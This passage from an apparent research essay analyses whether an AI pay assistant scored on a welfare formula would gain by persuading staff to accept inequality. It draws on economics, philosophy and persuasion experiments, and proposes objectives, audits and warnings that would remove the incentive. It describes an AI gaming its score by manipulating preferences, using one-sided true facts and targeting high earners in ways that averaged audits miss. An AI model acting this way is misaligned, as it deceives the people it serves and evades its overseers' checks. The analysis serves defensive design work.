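Narrowing the gap to 20 adds 16 points at first but only 8 in the long run, because the colleagues come to expect more equality. Widening it to 60 subtracts 16 points at first but only 8 in the long run. A far-sighted AI therefore has less reason to redistribute or to avoid widening the gap, even if it never tries to persuade anyone.

An AI's influence on what people consider fair is harder to judge when actual inequality is also changing. Suppose some of a company's offices introduce an AI assistant. Over the next year, pay gaps widen across the company, and the gap that staff in those offices consider fair rises from 20 to 34. If it rose from 20 to 30 in similar offices without the assistant, the assistant probably accounts for only 4 points of the 14-point rise. A before-and-after comparison alone would attribute all 14 to the assistant.

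Even this comparison works only if pay changed in the same way in both sets of offices. An assistant that advises managers on salaries may have helped widen the pay gaps that staff then adjusted to. A company that searched the assistant's conversations for persuasion would not detect this, so it would need to record the assistant's advice on pay as well as its answers to staff.

### Satisfaction and preferences

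The happiness surveys all measure reported satisfaction, meaning how people rate their lives or feelings, rather than how well their preferences are satisfied. Alesina and colleagues treat happiness answers as a reasonable substitute for observing people's choices, but the two can differ. An employee might choose to give up 5 units of pay to narrow a colleague's pay gap, yet feel no happier when it narrows. The employee's beta would be positive, but a satisfaction survey would not detect it.

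The weak correlation in the meta-analysis is therefore reassuring only if the AI is scored by people's satisfaction. If the company instead measures alpha and beta from people's choices and puts them into the formula, halving both weights still raises the two colleagues' score from 68 to 84, even if neither feels better.

Survey answers also depend on how people understand the question. *Do conservatives really have better mental well-being than liberals?* suggests that part of the gap between conservatives' and liberals' self-rated mental health comes from stigma around the term "mental health". An assistant could raise its score by changing how staff talk about their feelings without improving how they feel.

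A lower earner who accepts a pay gap still has less money for rent or medical care, and less power to refuse a bad offer. Some of this shows up in satisfaction. In the American data, an increase of one standard deviation in income raised the share of people who were very happy by 11.9 percentage points in the poorer half but only 4.2 points in the richer half. If these figures reflect the effect of income itself, moving money from rich to poor would raise average happiness even if nobody minded inequality. An AI scored by satisfaction would have this additional reason to redistribute, which the Fehr-Schmidt formula leaves out because it counts every extra pound of a person's own pay equally.

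### How much satisfaction an optimizer could gain

This estimate of the gain from persuasion assumes that the whole correlation between acceptance and satisfaction is causal, which favors a larger estimate than the longitudinal results support. It also assumes that an assistant can change acceptance of inequality as much as chatbots changed views on economic policy in the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. The New Zealanders' satisfaction had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale, which gives the following gains.

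| Persuasion | Shift in acceptance (standard deviations) | Gain if the correlation is 0.07 | Gain if the correlation is 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 0.003 points | 0.02 points |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.03 points | 0.18 points |
| A much larger change in outlook | 1 | 0.09 points | 0.5 points |

The meta-analysis supports the lower correlation, while the higher one is the largest that Valdes found within a single month. If the relationship within each person is what matters, the best current estimate is no detectable gain. The effect of an open conversation would also fade.

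The European data on inequality suggest an effect of similar size. If the estimate by Alesina and colleagues held down to complete equality, 30 points below the average Gini index in their sample, eliminating inequality would raise the share of people who are very satisfied by about 17 percentage points. In the formula, complete indifference to inequality would have the same effect, and reducing people's aversion by a tenth would raise the share by 1.7 percentage points. This is roughly 0.05 standard deviations of satisfaction, compared with 0.025 for an open conversation at the lower correlation. The extrapolation is very rough because no country in the data had a Gini index below 23. Some of the unhappiness may also come from effects of inequality that persuasion would not change.

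Persuading people to accept inequality would therefore probably raise their reported satisfaction by only a few hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale, and possibly not at all. A pay rise, or hiding colleagues' salaries, may well do more. But persuasion takes so little effort that an AI able to predict even a tiny gain would still have a reason to pursue it.

Surveys would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a gain of 0.025 standard deviations. A supplier serving hundreds of companies could survey that many people, but most single employers could not.

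## Ethical arguments: whether lowering inequity aversion is ever a real gain

Halving the poorer colleague's alpha raises their score from 11.2 to 20.6 while their pay stays at 30. Even if the colleague reported feeling better in a survey, we could still ask whether they were better off. The answer determines whether the incentive leads to harm. If the extra 9.4 points are a real gain, an AI that produces them has done what its designer wanted.

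### Wants that shrink to fit the options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable against all forms of utilitarianism in *Sour grapes* (1982). If only the satisfaction of wants counts, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because it no longer wants them. But it stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them. Elster asks why people's wants should settle what is just when the lack of a choice may have shaped those wants. Philosophers call wants shaped this way adaptive preferences.

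Suppose the poorer colleague has asked for a raise three times, the company has refused each time, and the colleague has concluded that money isn't worth caring about. The score improves as a result. If we follow Elster, the colleague's contentment can't justify the gap, because that contentment came from the company's refusal to close it.

In a 1983 book, also called *Sour Grapes*, Elster distinguishes adaptation, which nobody plans, from manipulation by other people. An assistant that persuades staff to mind pay gaps less is closer to manipulation, but it could also speed up adaptation, for example by repeatedly and truthfully reminding the colleague that the company rarely gives raises.

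Another objection to relying on satisfaction, made by the economist Amartya Sen, is that people can get used to serious deprivation. He cites a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in Kerala, who did not protest when women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Sen and Nussbaum would judge people's situations largely by what they are able to do and to be. By that standard, persuasion does not help the poorer colleague, because 30 buys the same things as before.

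These arguments apply to different cases. If 30 is a comfortable salary, Sen's point about deprivation barely applies, but Elster's still does, because the colleague stopped minding only when they ran out of options. Jayamma's case also involves discrimination. An employer who pays a woman less than men for the same work underpays her, even if she is well paid and no longer minds.

Adaptation is not always a mistake, though. *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?* (Farber, 2003) quotes a book by Kaplow and Shavell, who argue that when people adapt to a disability more easily than others expect, compensation should reflect the harm they actually suffer, not the harm they feared beforehand. Many disabled people would also object to an outsider who dismissed their satisfaction with life as resignation. The poorer colleague may likewise overestimate how much the pay gap will bother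 them in a year.

Farber thinks this reasoning leaves society free to manipulate people's desires. He imagines a change in accident law that saves everyone a penny on insurance and causes one more disabling accident. If the victim adapts and, thanks to powerful painkillers, ends up happier than before, everybody has gained by Kaplow and Shavell's measure. Farber calls this the "Prozac principle". Persuading the poorer colleague is like giving the painkillers, but the company could still narrow the pay gap, while nobody can undo the accident. Adaptation seems easiest to defend when the situation can't be changed.

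### Why losing envy can be a gain

Envy hurts the people who feel it. The poorer colleague has less money and is also unhappy about it, and removing the unhappiness would help them even if they still had less money. The Ten Commandments forbid coveting, Stoics and Buddhists teach detachment from what other people have, and some people pay therapists to help them stop comparing themselves with others. If the colleague came to accept the gap through therapy, their friends would probably congratulate them. It would be odd to call the same change a harm only because an AI helped cause it.

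Elster accepts that people can change their own wants for the better. His 1983 book contrasts adaptation with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires, as the Stoics recommended. Adaptation usually makes people devalue what they can't have, while character planning tends to make them value what they do have. A colleague who learns to enjoy their own work is in a better position than one who decides that well-paid people must be miserable. Both may have the same lower alpha, so this difference wouldn't show up in the welfare score.

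Some economists have argued that envious people should be the ones to adjust. Kiesling's *Whitman And Wilkinson On Changing Preferences* discusses Will Wilkinson's reply to the economist Richard Layard, who had treated other people's higher status as a harm that might justify government action. Wilkinson used the economist Ronald Coase's idea that whoever can avoid a harm most easily should do so. Sometimes that will be the envious person, who can stop being envious. Glen Whitman extended the idea to airport noise, where the easiest solution might be for the neighbours to start liking the sound of the planes.

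Kiesling finds the argument intriguing but struggles to see how economists could use it, because it is hard to show that changing someone's preferences was the cheapest option. An AI that predicts how each message will affect each employee could routinely compare the costs of the options. But if an airport secretly conditioned its neighbours to like the noise, they would have a complaint even if conditioning them was the cheapest option and they now liked the noise.

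Legal scholars have also defended changing preferences on purpose. Porat, in *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, argues that the state should often raise welfare by changing people's preferences instead of satisfying existing ones, and describes seven kinds of case in which the usual objections are weaker. This defence is harder to extend to a company that saves money when its staff stop asking for raises, because a democratic government at least has to answer to the people whose preferences it changes.

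### Resentment at having less and unease at having more

Alpha combines at least two feelings, envy and resentment, and an AI that has only a value for alpha can't distinguish them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls writes that envious people dislike others having more, whereas resentful people believe that someone has wronged them and should be able to explain how. The poorer colleague may be glad to lose pure envy, which is painful, but relieving them of resentment may take away a legitimate complaint.

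Lowering alpha can also cost people money, as when responders in the ultimatum game come to accept lower offers. But the person who loses money is the one whose attitude changed, and an employee might knowingly accept that loss for peace of mind.

Lowering beta shifts the harm to somebody else. In the same game, a proposer who feels less guilty may stop offering an equal split, and the responder then gets less. The richer colleague may be glad to lose their guilt, but their consent isn't enough to justify the change, because the poorer colleague would bear the loss. This is a good reason to protect beta more strictly than alpha.

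A score that counts guilt as a loss works against such protection. Gilbert and Hayashi study the problem in *Do Good Citizens Need Good Laws?*, using a model of a driver who might injure a pedestrian. Here is a simplified version without legal liability. A selfish driver takes no care and has a 20% chance of causing an injury that costs the pedestrian 100, so the expected cost is 20. A driver with a conscience also suffers half of any harm they cause, so it is worth spending 3 to drive more slowly, which reduces the chance of injury to 12%.

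| Driver | Pedestrian's expected loss | Cost of taking care | Driver's expected guilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Has a guilty conscience | 12 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Takes care out of habit or duty | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

The pedestrian is much safer with the conscientious driver, but the total cost is higher. An AI that minimized total cost would prefer to remove the driver's conscience. Gilbert and Hayashi conclude that lawmakers who want to make people more caring must either assume that the extra safety is worth the guilt or leave the guilt out of the calculation. They call the second option the "virtue paradox", because it means teaching people to care and then ignoring the distress this causes. Like Baqaee and Burstein, they also doubt that economics can compare welfare before and after preferences change.

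Unease at having more than others can still be excessive. Someone who earned their salary fairly but can't spend any of it without shame would benefit from help. But a welfare-maximizing AI gains most by lowering the beta of the person furthest ahead, whether or not that person's guilt is excessive.

### Whether fairness is a taste

The driver in the last row of the table takes care without feeling guilty. Sen called this kind of motive commitment in *Rational Fools* (1977) and distinguished it from sympathy. You feel sympathy if hearing about torture makes you sick, and ending the torture makes you feel better. Your motive is commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to help stop it.

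The distinction affects how we should interpret choices between allocations. The richer colleague would accept an equal split of 56.8 each in place of the present incomes, so the welfare score deducts 13.2 points for the gap. That deduction is reasonable if they act from sympathy. If they act from commitment, the gap may not make them feel any worse, and the 13.2 is only what they would sacrifice for a principle. In that case, halving beta adds 6.6 points to the score without making anyone feel better.

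Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, define a person's tastes as concerning only what that person receives. They class aversion to income inequality as a value, a view about how to rank outcomes for society. They test whether someone's tastes and values are consistent by imagining that everyone shared that person's tastes. One of their examples is Bob, a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration but employs an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. Bob fails the test, but the test doesn't determine whether he should dismiss the babysitter or change his politics. A colleague who believes in equality but likes earning more than others may have a similar conflict. An AI could resolve it by talking the colleague out of believing in equality, so making people more consistent doesn't show that the AI has improved them.

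If "this is unfair" is a judgment about the world, removing the judgment doesn't change the situation it describes. Suppose a worker resents being poorer than a colleague because the company has never paid the worker for overtime. An AI assistant could persuade the worker to stop resenting the gap, but the company would still owe the money.

The same difficulty arises even if we treat fairness as a preference. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied only if what the person prefers happens, whatever they know or feel about it. By this definition, a pay rise that narrows the gap can satisfy the colleague's preference for a smaller gap, but persuasion can only remove it. Persuasion counts as a gain only if we also assume that people are better off with fewer unsatisfied preferences.

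Several critics of Kaplow and Shavell object to treating fairness as a taste. Farber lists the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth's reply to them, *The Taste for Fairness* (2002), among the critiques that question whether satisfying preferences amounts to well-being. Kornhauser (2003) argues that preferences that include concerns about justice shouldn't be added up the way welfarism requires. He also distinguishes raw preferences, such as liking chocolate more than vanilla, from judgments, which can be mistaken. *Should we all be welfare economists?*, an essay by a colleague of Kaplow and Shavell, argues that people can rationally value some things more than their own well-being. If the poorer colleague would rather be angry about an unfair salary than content with it, these critics can say that an AI that removes the anger makes that person happier but takes away something they value more.

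Kaplow and Shavell reply that they do not treat all tastes alike. If people want to lynch a suspect just after a terrible crime, an analyst should consider whether they would regret it once they had calmed down. A designer could apply this to pay by not measuring alpha on the day staff first see each other's salaries. But Kaplow and Shavell insist that someone who really cares about fairness must have some underlying desire, such as wanting to avoid guilt. Without one, they say, a view about fairness is an opinion about policy or ethics, not part of the person's well-being. So they could agree that a score based on choices includes more than well-being if some of those choices express pure commitment.

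Kaplow and Shavell also compare a person whose moral views are mistaken with one who eats poison. The person with mistaken views may never learn of the mistake or regret it, but the person who eats poison suffers either way. Low pay is more like the poison, since the poorer colleague has less money whether or not they mind. Kaplow and Shavell can therefore answer Sen in part, because the score still counts the colleague's income as only 30. Persuasion removes the additional deduction for unfairness. They and their critics disagree about whether unfairness matters apart from its effects on people, and that determines whether removing the deduction loses anything of value.

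### What Kaplow and Shavell say about changing preferences

Section VIII.B of Kaplow and Shavell's book covers preferences and well-being, including how law affects preferences. In the article version, which Gilbert and Hayashi quote, they accept that a policy people now oppose may change their preferences and so raise welfare in the long run, and that strengthening people's positive feelings for others tends to be socially valuable. That would presumably include raising beta, even though a higher beta lowers the Fehr-Schmidt score when the gap stays the same. Kaplow and Shavell are considering how people treat each other over time, whereas the score in the 30 and 70 example measures only how they feel about a fixed gap.

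They also warn against a small group, such as like-minded philosophers, imposing its idea of a good life on everyone else. In a passage that Farber quotes, they reject "cleansed" preferences, where a welfare count replaces people's actual preferences with better ones, because this conflicts with people's autonomy. They object to changing preferences in the count. An AI that makes staff less resentful and then counts their new preferences accurately doesn't break this rule, but it interferes with the staff more than an analyst who only changes a spreadsheet.

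Another part of the section makes it harder for people to object in advance. According to Farber, Kaplow and Shavell treat a failure to foresee one's own future preferences as a kind of imperfect information. If the poorer colleague says today that they don't want to be talked out of their resentment, an AI could reply that they have failed to foresee how content they will be afterwards. That reply would be reasonable about adapting to a disability, but here the AI would cause the change it predicts.

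The worry about creating wants and then satisfying them is much older than AI. The law professor Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports (2004), raises it against Kaplow and Shavell and traces it to the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century social critics who thought markets manufacture the preferences they serve. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies it to AI systems that both persuade people and respond to their preferences. Such a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has created, intensified or narrowed. People's choices are then no longer independent evidence of what is good for them.

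Ruan proposes valuing a system by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Below certain critical thresholds, a gain in one area could not make up for a loss in another. Persuading the poorer colleague would add little by this measure if they still earned 30, and it might count as a loss if it weakened their control over their own life. Relief from distress could still count as a gain in health. Ruan deliberately gives no formula, so we can't use the theory to calculate how much relief would justify a weaker position in the next pay negotiation. Ruan has not tested this conceptual proposal on an AI system.

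### Testing one true message

Suppose the two colleagues earn the same hourly rate, but one works 56 hours a week and earns 70, while the other works 24 and earns 30. The assistant explains this to the poorer colleague, who then minds the gap half as much. That colleague may still believe just as firmly in equal pay for equal work. But the alpha that the company measures in a staff survey can fall anyway, as it can with television stories about hard work, and the colleague's score then rises to 20.6.

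We can judge whether such a change is legitimate by asking whether the person consented, whether they endorse the change both before and after it, whether it came about through reasons instead of manipulation, and whether they can reverse it. The table applies these tests to the same true message in two situations. In the first, the colleague chose to work 24 hours and asked why the other person earns more. In the second, the colleague had asked for longer hours and the company had refused, and the assistant brings up the hours without being asked and doesn't mention the refusal.

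| Test | Chose short hours and asked about the gap | Wanted longer hours and did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, to an honest answer | No |
| Endorsement before | Likely | Unlikely, if they knew what the assistant would leave out |
| Endorsement after | Likely | Also likely, unless they notice the omission |
| Reasons, not manipulation | Yes | The reason is true but one-sided |
| Reversibility | Yes | They can change their mind, but can't recover lost pay |

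An employee who asks one question about pay has not consented to months of messages designed to calm them down. Consent also counts for less at work than elsewhere, because staff may not feel free to refuse a system their employer has chosen.

Endorsement afterwards is the easiest test to pass and the least informative, since the AI has influenced the person endorsing the change. The legal scholar Robert Cooter proposed a stricter standard, under which a change counts as an improvement only if the person gains by both their old and new preferences. Gilbert and Hayashi cite it as a way to avoid choosing between the two. Suppose the poorer colleague becomes easier to work with once they mind the pay gap less, and the company raises their pay from 30 to 35. Their score rises from 11.2 to about 18.6 by their old alpha and from 20.6 to about 26.8 by their new one, so the change passes. If they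 bargain less hard and their pay falls to 28, both scores fall. If their pay stays at 30, neither score changes, so persuasion alone doesn't count as an improvement.

Reversibility limits the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't show that the change was sound. Elster's 1983 book even treats easy reversal as a sign of adaptation. Wants that merely fit the available options tend to change back when better options appear, whereas wants based on learning and experience tend to last. If the company offered the colleague full-time work and their old resentment returned at once, they had probably only resigned themselves to the gap. A colleague who had accepted the explanation about hours would not become resentful again at the offer, but should change their mind if the recorded hours turned out to be wrong.

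The test of reasons is the most useful one for a pay assistant, but it is hard to apply to a single message. Suppose the better-paid colleague works only 40 hours. At the same hourly rate they would earn 50, so hours explain only half of the pay gap of 40. The assistant could still truthfully tell anyone who asked that the colleague works longer hours, without mentioning the unexplained half of the gap. To detect this, the company would have to check whether the assistant volunteers facts that make staff mind a gap more as readily as facts that make them mind it less.

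## Objectives and rules that would remove the incentive

The company could change the objective so that reducing people's dislike of inequality no longer raises the assistant's score, instead of checking every answer for one-sidedness. Scoring by people's initial attitudes, using path-specific objectives and penalizing induced shifts in attitude are all meant to do this while still counting that dislike. The company could also stop counting it, or build concern for inequality into the formula that combines people's scores instead of drawing it from their preferences.

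### Leaving inequity aversion out of the score

Preference laundering means leaving some preferences, such as envy or spite, out of the welfare count. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) proposes it for utilitarians in *Laundering preferences*. Without it, they can't distinguish between the satisfaction a starving person gets from food and the satisfaction that person gets from sadism. The usual answer is to give the potential victims rights, but Goodin thinks this gives up on utilitarianism too early and that we should try laundering preferences first.

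Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains why Harsanyi wanted to exclude "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Harsanyi argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt somebody else. The Fehr-Schmidt score conflicts with this principle because it counts a gain for the poorer colleague even if the company cuts the richer one's pay and gives the money to nobody.

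In the slide presentation *Provably Beneficial AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the same idea to machines that serve human preferences. Russell would give zero weight to "negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism, pride and envy. For the two colleagues, this would remove envy (a positive alpha) from the score. It would also remove pleasure in being ahead (a negative beta), so the AI would no longer gain by making the richer colleague proud of the gap. But unease at having more than others (a positive beta) would stay in the score, because it isn't negative altruism.

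Without alpha, the present incomes score 30 for the poorer colleague and 56.8 for the richer one, a total of 86.8. Halving the richer colleague's beta raises the total to 93.4. The AI has no reason to make the poorer colleague less envious, but it still has a reason to make the richer one less guilty, which is more likely to harm someone else. The AI could also raise the total by bringing the poorer colleague to enjoy the richer one's success. With an alpha of −0.2, that pleasure would be altruistic and would add 8 points.

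The slides list changeable preferences as a separate difficulty, and Russell does not present laundering as a cure for it. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he asks whether machines should simply ignore envy and resentment, and separately warns against machines that satisfy preferences by modifying them "to fit the status quo".

A designer who wants to leave out envy also has to know what envy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* reports considerable controversy over how to define it, and a measured alpha doesn't separate envy from resentment. Harsanyi excluded both. Under his rule, if a worker resented a pay gap because the company never paid them for overtime, that legitimate complaint would be ignored.

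The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a cleaner division, which Chang discusses at length. Personal preferences concern what a person gets, and external preferences concern what other people get. Dworkin would count only the personal ones, and Harsanyi later came to agree. The score then no longer includes alpha or beta, and for the two colleagues it is their total pay. If they earn 30 and 70, the score is 100 regardless of how much anyone minds the gap, so the AI gains nothing directly from changing their attitudes.

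The score is also 100 when the split is 50 and 50, or 0 and 100. The AI therefore has no reason to narrow the gap, and if a transfer would lose any money, it has a reason not to make one. The company wanted to make its staff as well off as possible by their own judgment, including their judgment of unfair pay. This version of the objective leaves out how they judge unfair pay, so the AI no longer has an incentive to persuade them.

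Whether this is a loss depends on how one sees convictions about fairness. Chang points out that a utilitarian who counts people's moral views becomes partly a "political pollster", whose idea of the best policy depends on which beliefs are popular. That is a good argument for laundering when an AI can change the beliefs it polls. But Chang also cites the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them.

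Laundering can even override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose the richer colleague has a beta of 0.6. With incomes of 30 and 70, the colleagues' utilities are 11.2 and 46, so both would prefer incomes of 49 each. But the laundered score is 100 for the present incomes and 98 for the equal ones, so the AI would keep the present incomes.

Chang argues that a theory of fairness can avoid such results by giving priority to unanimous preferences and applying its other principles only when people disagree. The AI would then have to give each colleague 49, because both prefer that split. But it could score 2 points more if they disagreed, and they would disagree if the richer colleague's beta fell below 0.525. Giving priority to unanimous preferences therefore brings back a small incentive to lower beta.

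Another weakness is that the AI can have a reason to discourage people from acting on their inequity aversion. Chang notes that a planner who ignores the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling has a reason to make them recycle less, because their effort then looks wasted. Similarly, suppose the richer colleague has a beta of 0.7 and wants to give up 10 so that the poorer one receives 5. The gift would lower total pay from 100 to 95, so an AI scored on total pay gains 5 points by talking the richer colleague out of it.

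The gain can be much larger when people reject unfair offers. In an ultimatum game over 100, a responder with an alpha of 0.47 rejects an offer of 20, and both players get nothing. If the AI halves that alpha, the responder accepts, and the laundered score rises from 0 to 100. At work, employees who resent their pay may quit or put in less effort, which also leaves less to share. So an AI that doesn't count resentment may still gain by reducing it. To remove that gain too, the designer would have to make the objective ignore effects that pass through people's attitudes, as path-specific objectives do.

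### Putting fairness into the formula

A designer who wants a fair distribution can make the score depend only on what each person gets, but count an extra pound for less the more a person already has. Such a function is called concave. A common version comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who calculated the equal income that would be just as good as the actual, unequal ones. For two people with incomes x₁ and x₂, it is

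E = [(x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε)) / 2]^(1/(1−ε))

The designer chooses ε (epsilon), which sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the person with less. When ε is 0, E is the ordinary average. When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so E is instead the square root of the product x₁x₂. When ε is 2, incomes of 30 and 70 are as good as 42 each. The table doubles E to make it comparable with the earlier totals.

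| Incomes | Fehr-Schmidt, α + β = 0.8 | Fehr-Schmidt, α + β = 0.4 | Alpha and beta left out | Concave, ε = 0.5 | Concave, ε = 1 | Concave, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 and 70 | 68 | 84 | 100 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 84 |
| 40 and 60 | 84 | 92 | 100 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96 |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 and 60 (half the transfer lost) | 75 | 85 | 95 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 88.4 |

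Persuading the colleagues to care half as much about the gap raises the Fehr-Schmidt score from 68 to 84 but leaves the concave scores unchanged. Unlike the laundered score, the concave scores still fall as the gap widens. On this narrow test, a concave score does what the company needs because, as with Sen's measure, the weight on inequality doesn't come from anyone's feelings.

Somebody then has to choose ε, and the last row shows that the choice can determine whether the AI makes a transfer. If half of a transfer of 10 is lost, an AI with an ε of 0.5 doesn't make it, one with an ε of 2 does, and one with an ε of 1 is indifferent. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), who want designers to build welfare into learning algorithms explicitly, accept that weights on different people's outcomes express a value judgment, but add that equal weights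 do too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a plain sum is neutral, but it doesn't tell the company which ε to use.

The original proposal was attractive because the company could learn the weight on inequality from its staff. It might try to do the same here by choosing the ε that best matches their present alpha and beta. But matching the Fehr-Schmidt score of 68 at 30 and 70 requires an ε of about 6.5, while matching the score of 84 at 40 and 60 requires about 15. No single ε reproduces the colleagues' preferences, so the company would have to decide which cases matter most. If it later surveyed staff again and updated ε, the AI would gain by changing their answers.

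A concave rule also lets the AI raise its score by changing other wants if the company applies the rule to how well people's preferences are satisfied instead of to their pay. Suppose the poorer colleague earns 30 and wants things that cost 60, while the richer one earns 70 and wants things that cost 100. They can afford 50% and 70% of what they want. With an ε of 2, the score is 58%, the same as if each could afford 58%. If the AI persuades the poorer colleague to give up on buying a flat, so that their wants cost only 40, they can afford 75% and the score rises to 72%. Increasing the richer colleague's percentage by the same 25 points would raise the score only to 66%.

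The rule gives the most weight to whoever is least satisfied, so the AI has the most reason to lower that person's hopes. This would be the kind of adaptive preference that worried Elster, but caused by the AI. If a designer prevents the AI from changing people's attitudes to fairness but not their ambitions, it may lower their ambitions instead.

A concave rule for preference satisfaction also faces a theoretical objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how researchers use a theorem of Harsanyi's to argue for adding up preferences. By this theorem, if the AI and the people it serves all follow the standard axioms for choosing under uncertainty, and the AI respects preferences that everyone shares, its objective must be a weighted sum of their utilities, which excludes a concave rule.

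Suppose a coin toss would give one colleague everything they want and the other nothing, while another plan would give each 45% of what they want. If satisfaction measures utility, each colleague expects 50% from the coin toss. But whichever way the coin falls, a concave rule with an ε of 0.5 values the result the same as giving each colleague 25%, so the AI chooses the other plan even though both prefer the coin toss. Some people would approve, since the coin toss leaves somebody with nothing, but the company could not then claim that the AI only does what its staff want.

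Applying the rule to pay avoids both problems but creates others, because pay is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. If the poorer colleague earns 30 because they chose to work 24 hours a week, the AI scores higher by persuading them to work 56. The AI can also still favour transfers that people would refuse. With an ε of 2, the transfer raises its score even though half the money is lost, but the richer colleague agrees only if their beta is above two thirds. The AI therefore has a reason to make them feel more guilty. That may help the poorer colleague, but the AI would still be changing the richer colleague's feelings to raise its score.

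### Separating pay decisions from conversations

The company could keep its original score and limit what the AI can do to raise it. One system would advise managers on salaries and be judged by the welfare score. Another would answer staff questions and be judged only on whether its answers were accurate and complete.

A system that advises only on salaries can't directly raise its welfare score through persuasive conversations. If a system that also talks with the colleagues has already persuaded them, a transfer that loses half the money adds only 1 point, so even a small extra cost would rule it out. The same transfer adds 7 points for the salary-only system, which has no cheaper alternative. The poorer colleague is then more likely to end up with 35 instead of 30.

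But a salary adviser can affect attitudes without talking to staff, for example by recommending job titles that make salaries hard to compare or suggesting what managers should say in pay reviews. The separation also fails if the company uses the same staff survey to choose between versions of both systems, because this selects for an answering system that makes people content. It also prevents the salary adviser from explaining salaries to staff, even though the adviser is best placed to do so because it has the company's reasons for setting them.

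An audit that compares attitudes in offices with and without the assistant could catch some of the influence that other safeguards miss. Suppose the company withdraws the assistant if the sum of alpha and beta falls by more than 0.1 relative to offices without it. In the example of the two colleagues, the AI could still gain up to 4 points a month without triggering the rule.

Averages also fail to reveal persuasion aimed at the highest earners, which raises the total score most. For the five colleagues who earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150, lowering everyone's beta by 0.1 adds 14.5 points to the total score. Lowering only the highest earner's beta by 0.5 also reduces the average by 0.1, but adds about 56 points. An audit would therefore need to report results separately for high and low earners, which would leave fewer people in each group and make small shifts even harder to detect.

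### Warning the people it talks to

Warnings are meant to make people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested them on 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had three exchanges with ChatGPT, which was instructed to try to change their mind while remaining truthful. Beforehand, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others also read about donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that suggested the same bias.

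| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the rejected view (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the stronger warning runs from 16% to 40%. A more even-handed notice, which said AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this, had no detectable effect. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, so they don't seem to have just stopped listening. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards.

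Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with a general message. They told people that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and on 15 other political topics, such warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

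The two general messages may have had different effects because one describes a flaw that developers try to fix, while the other describes an intention to persuade. Nobody has tested them side by side, and the experiments used different topics and measures. But the difference fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing a chatbot's instructions to persuade halved the chatbot's effect. A pay assistant should probably carry a notice of what its score rewards, since a warning about possible errors may have no effect.

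Even the more successful warning leaves much of the incentive in place. If it cut the effect on the two colleagues by 48%, persuasion would lower the sum of their weights from 0.8 to about 0.59 instead of 0.4, and would add 8.3 points a month instead of 16. If the change lasted, persuasion would produce a net gain from the fourth month instead of the third. The AI could also make up for the warning by raising the subject more often. People in these experiments read a warning just before one conversation, so it is unclear whether staff would still heed it after a year.

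Warnings can also make people resist information they need. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, 34% of people who saw no message fully abandoned the view that economists reject, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. An employee who has learned to distrust the assistant may dismiss an accurate explanation of a pay gap or an accurate statement that the company underpays them.

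### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if someone sells or uses an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also be intended to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, and the system must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

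The hardest case for such a rule is one in which the assistant changes people's attitudes slowly, pleasantly and without saying anything false. Suppose that for a year it answers every question about pay politely and accurately, but chooses facts that make the pay gaps seem reasonable. Staff enjoy talking to it, and by the end of the year the gaps bother them half as much as before.

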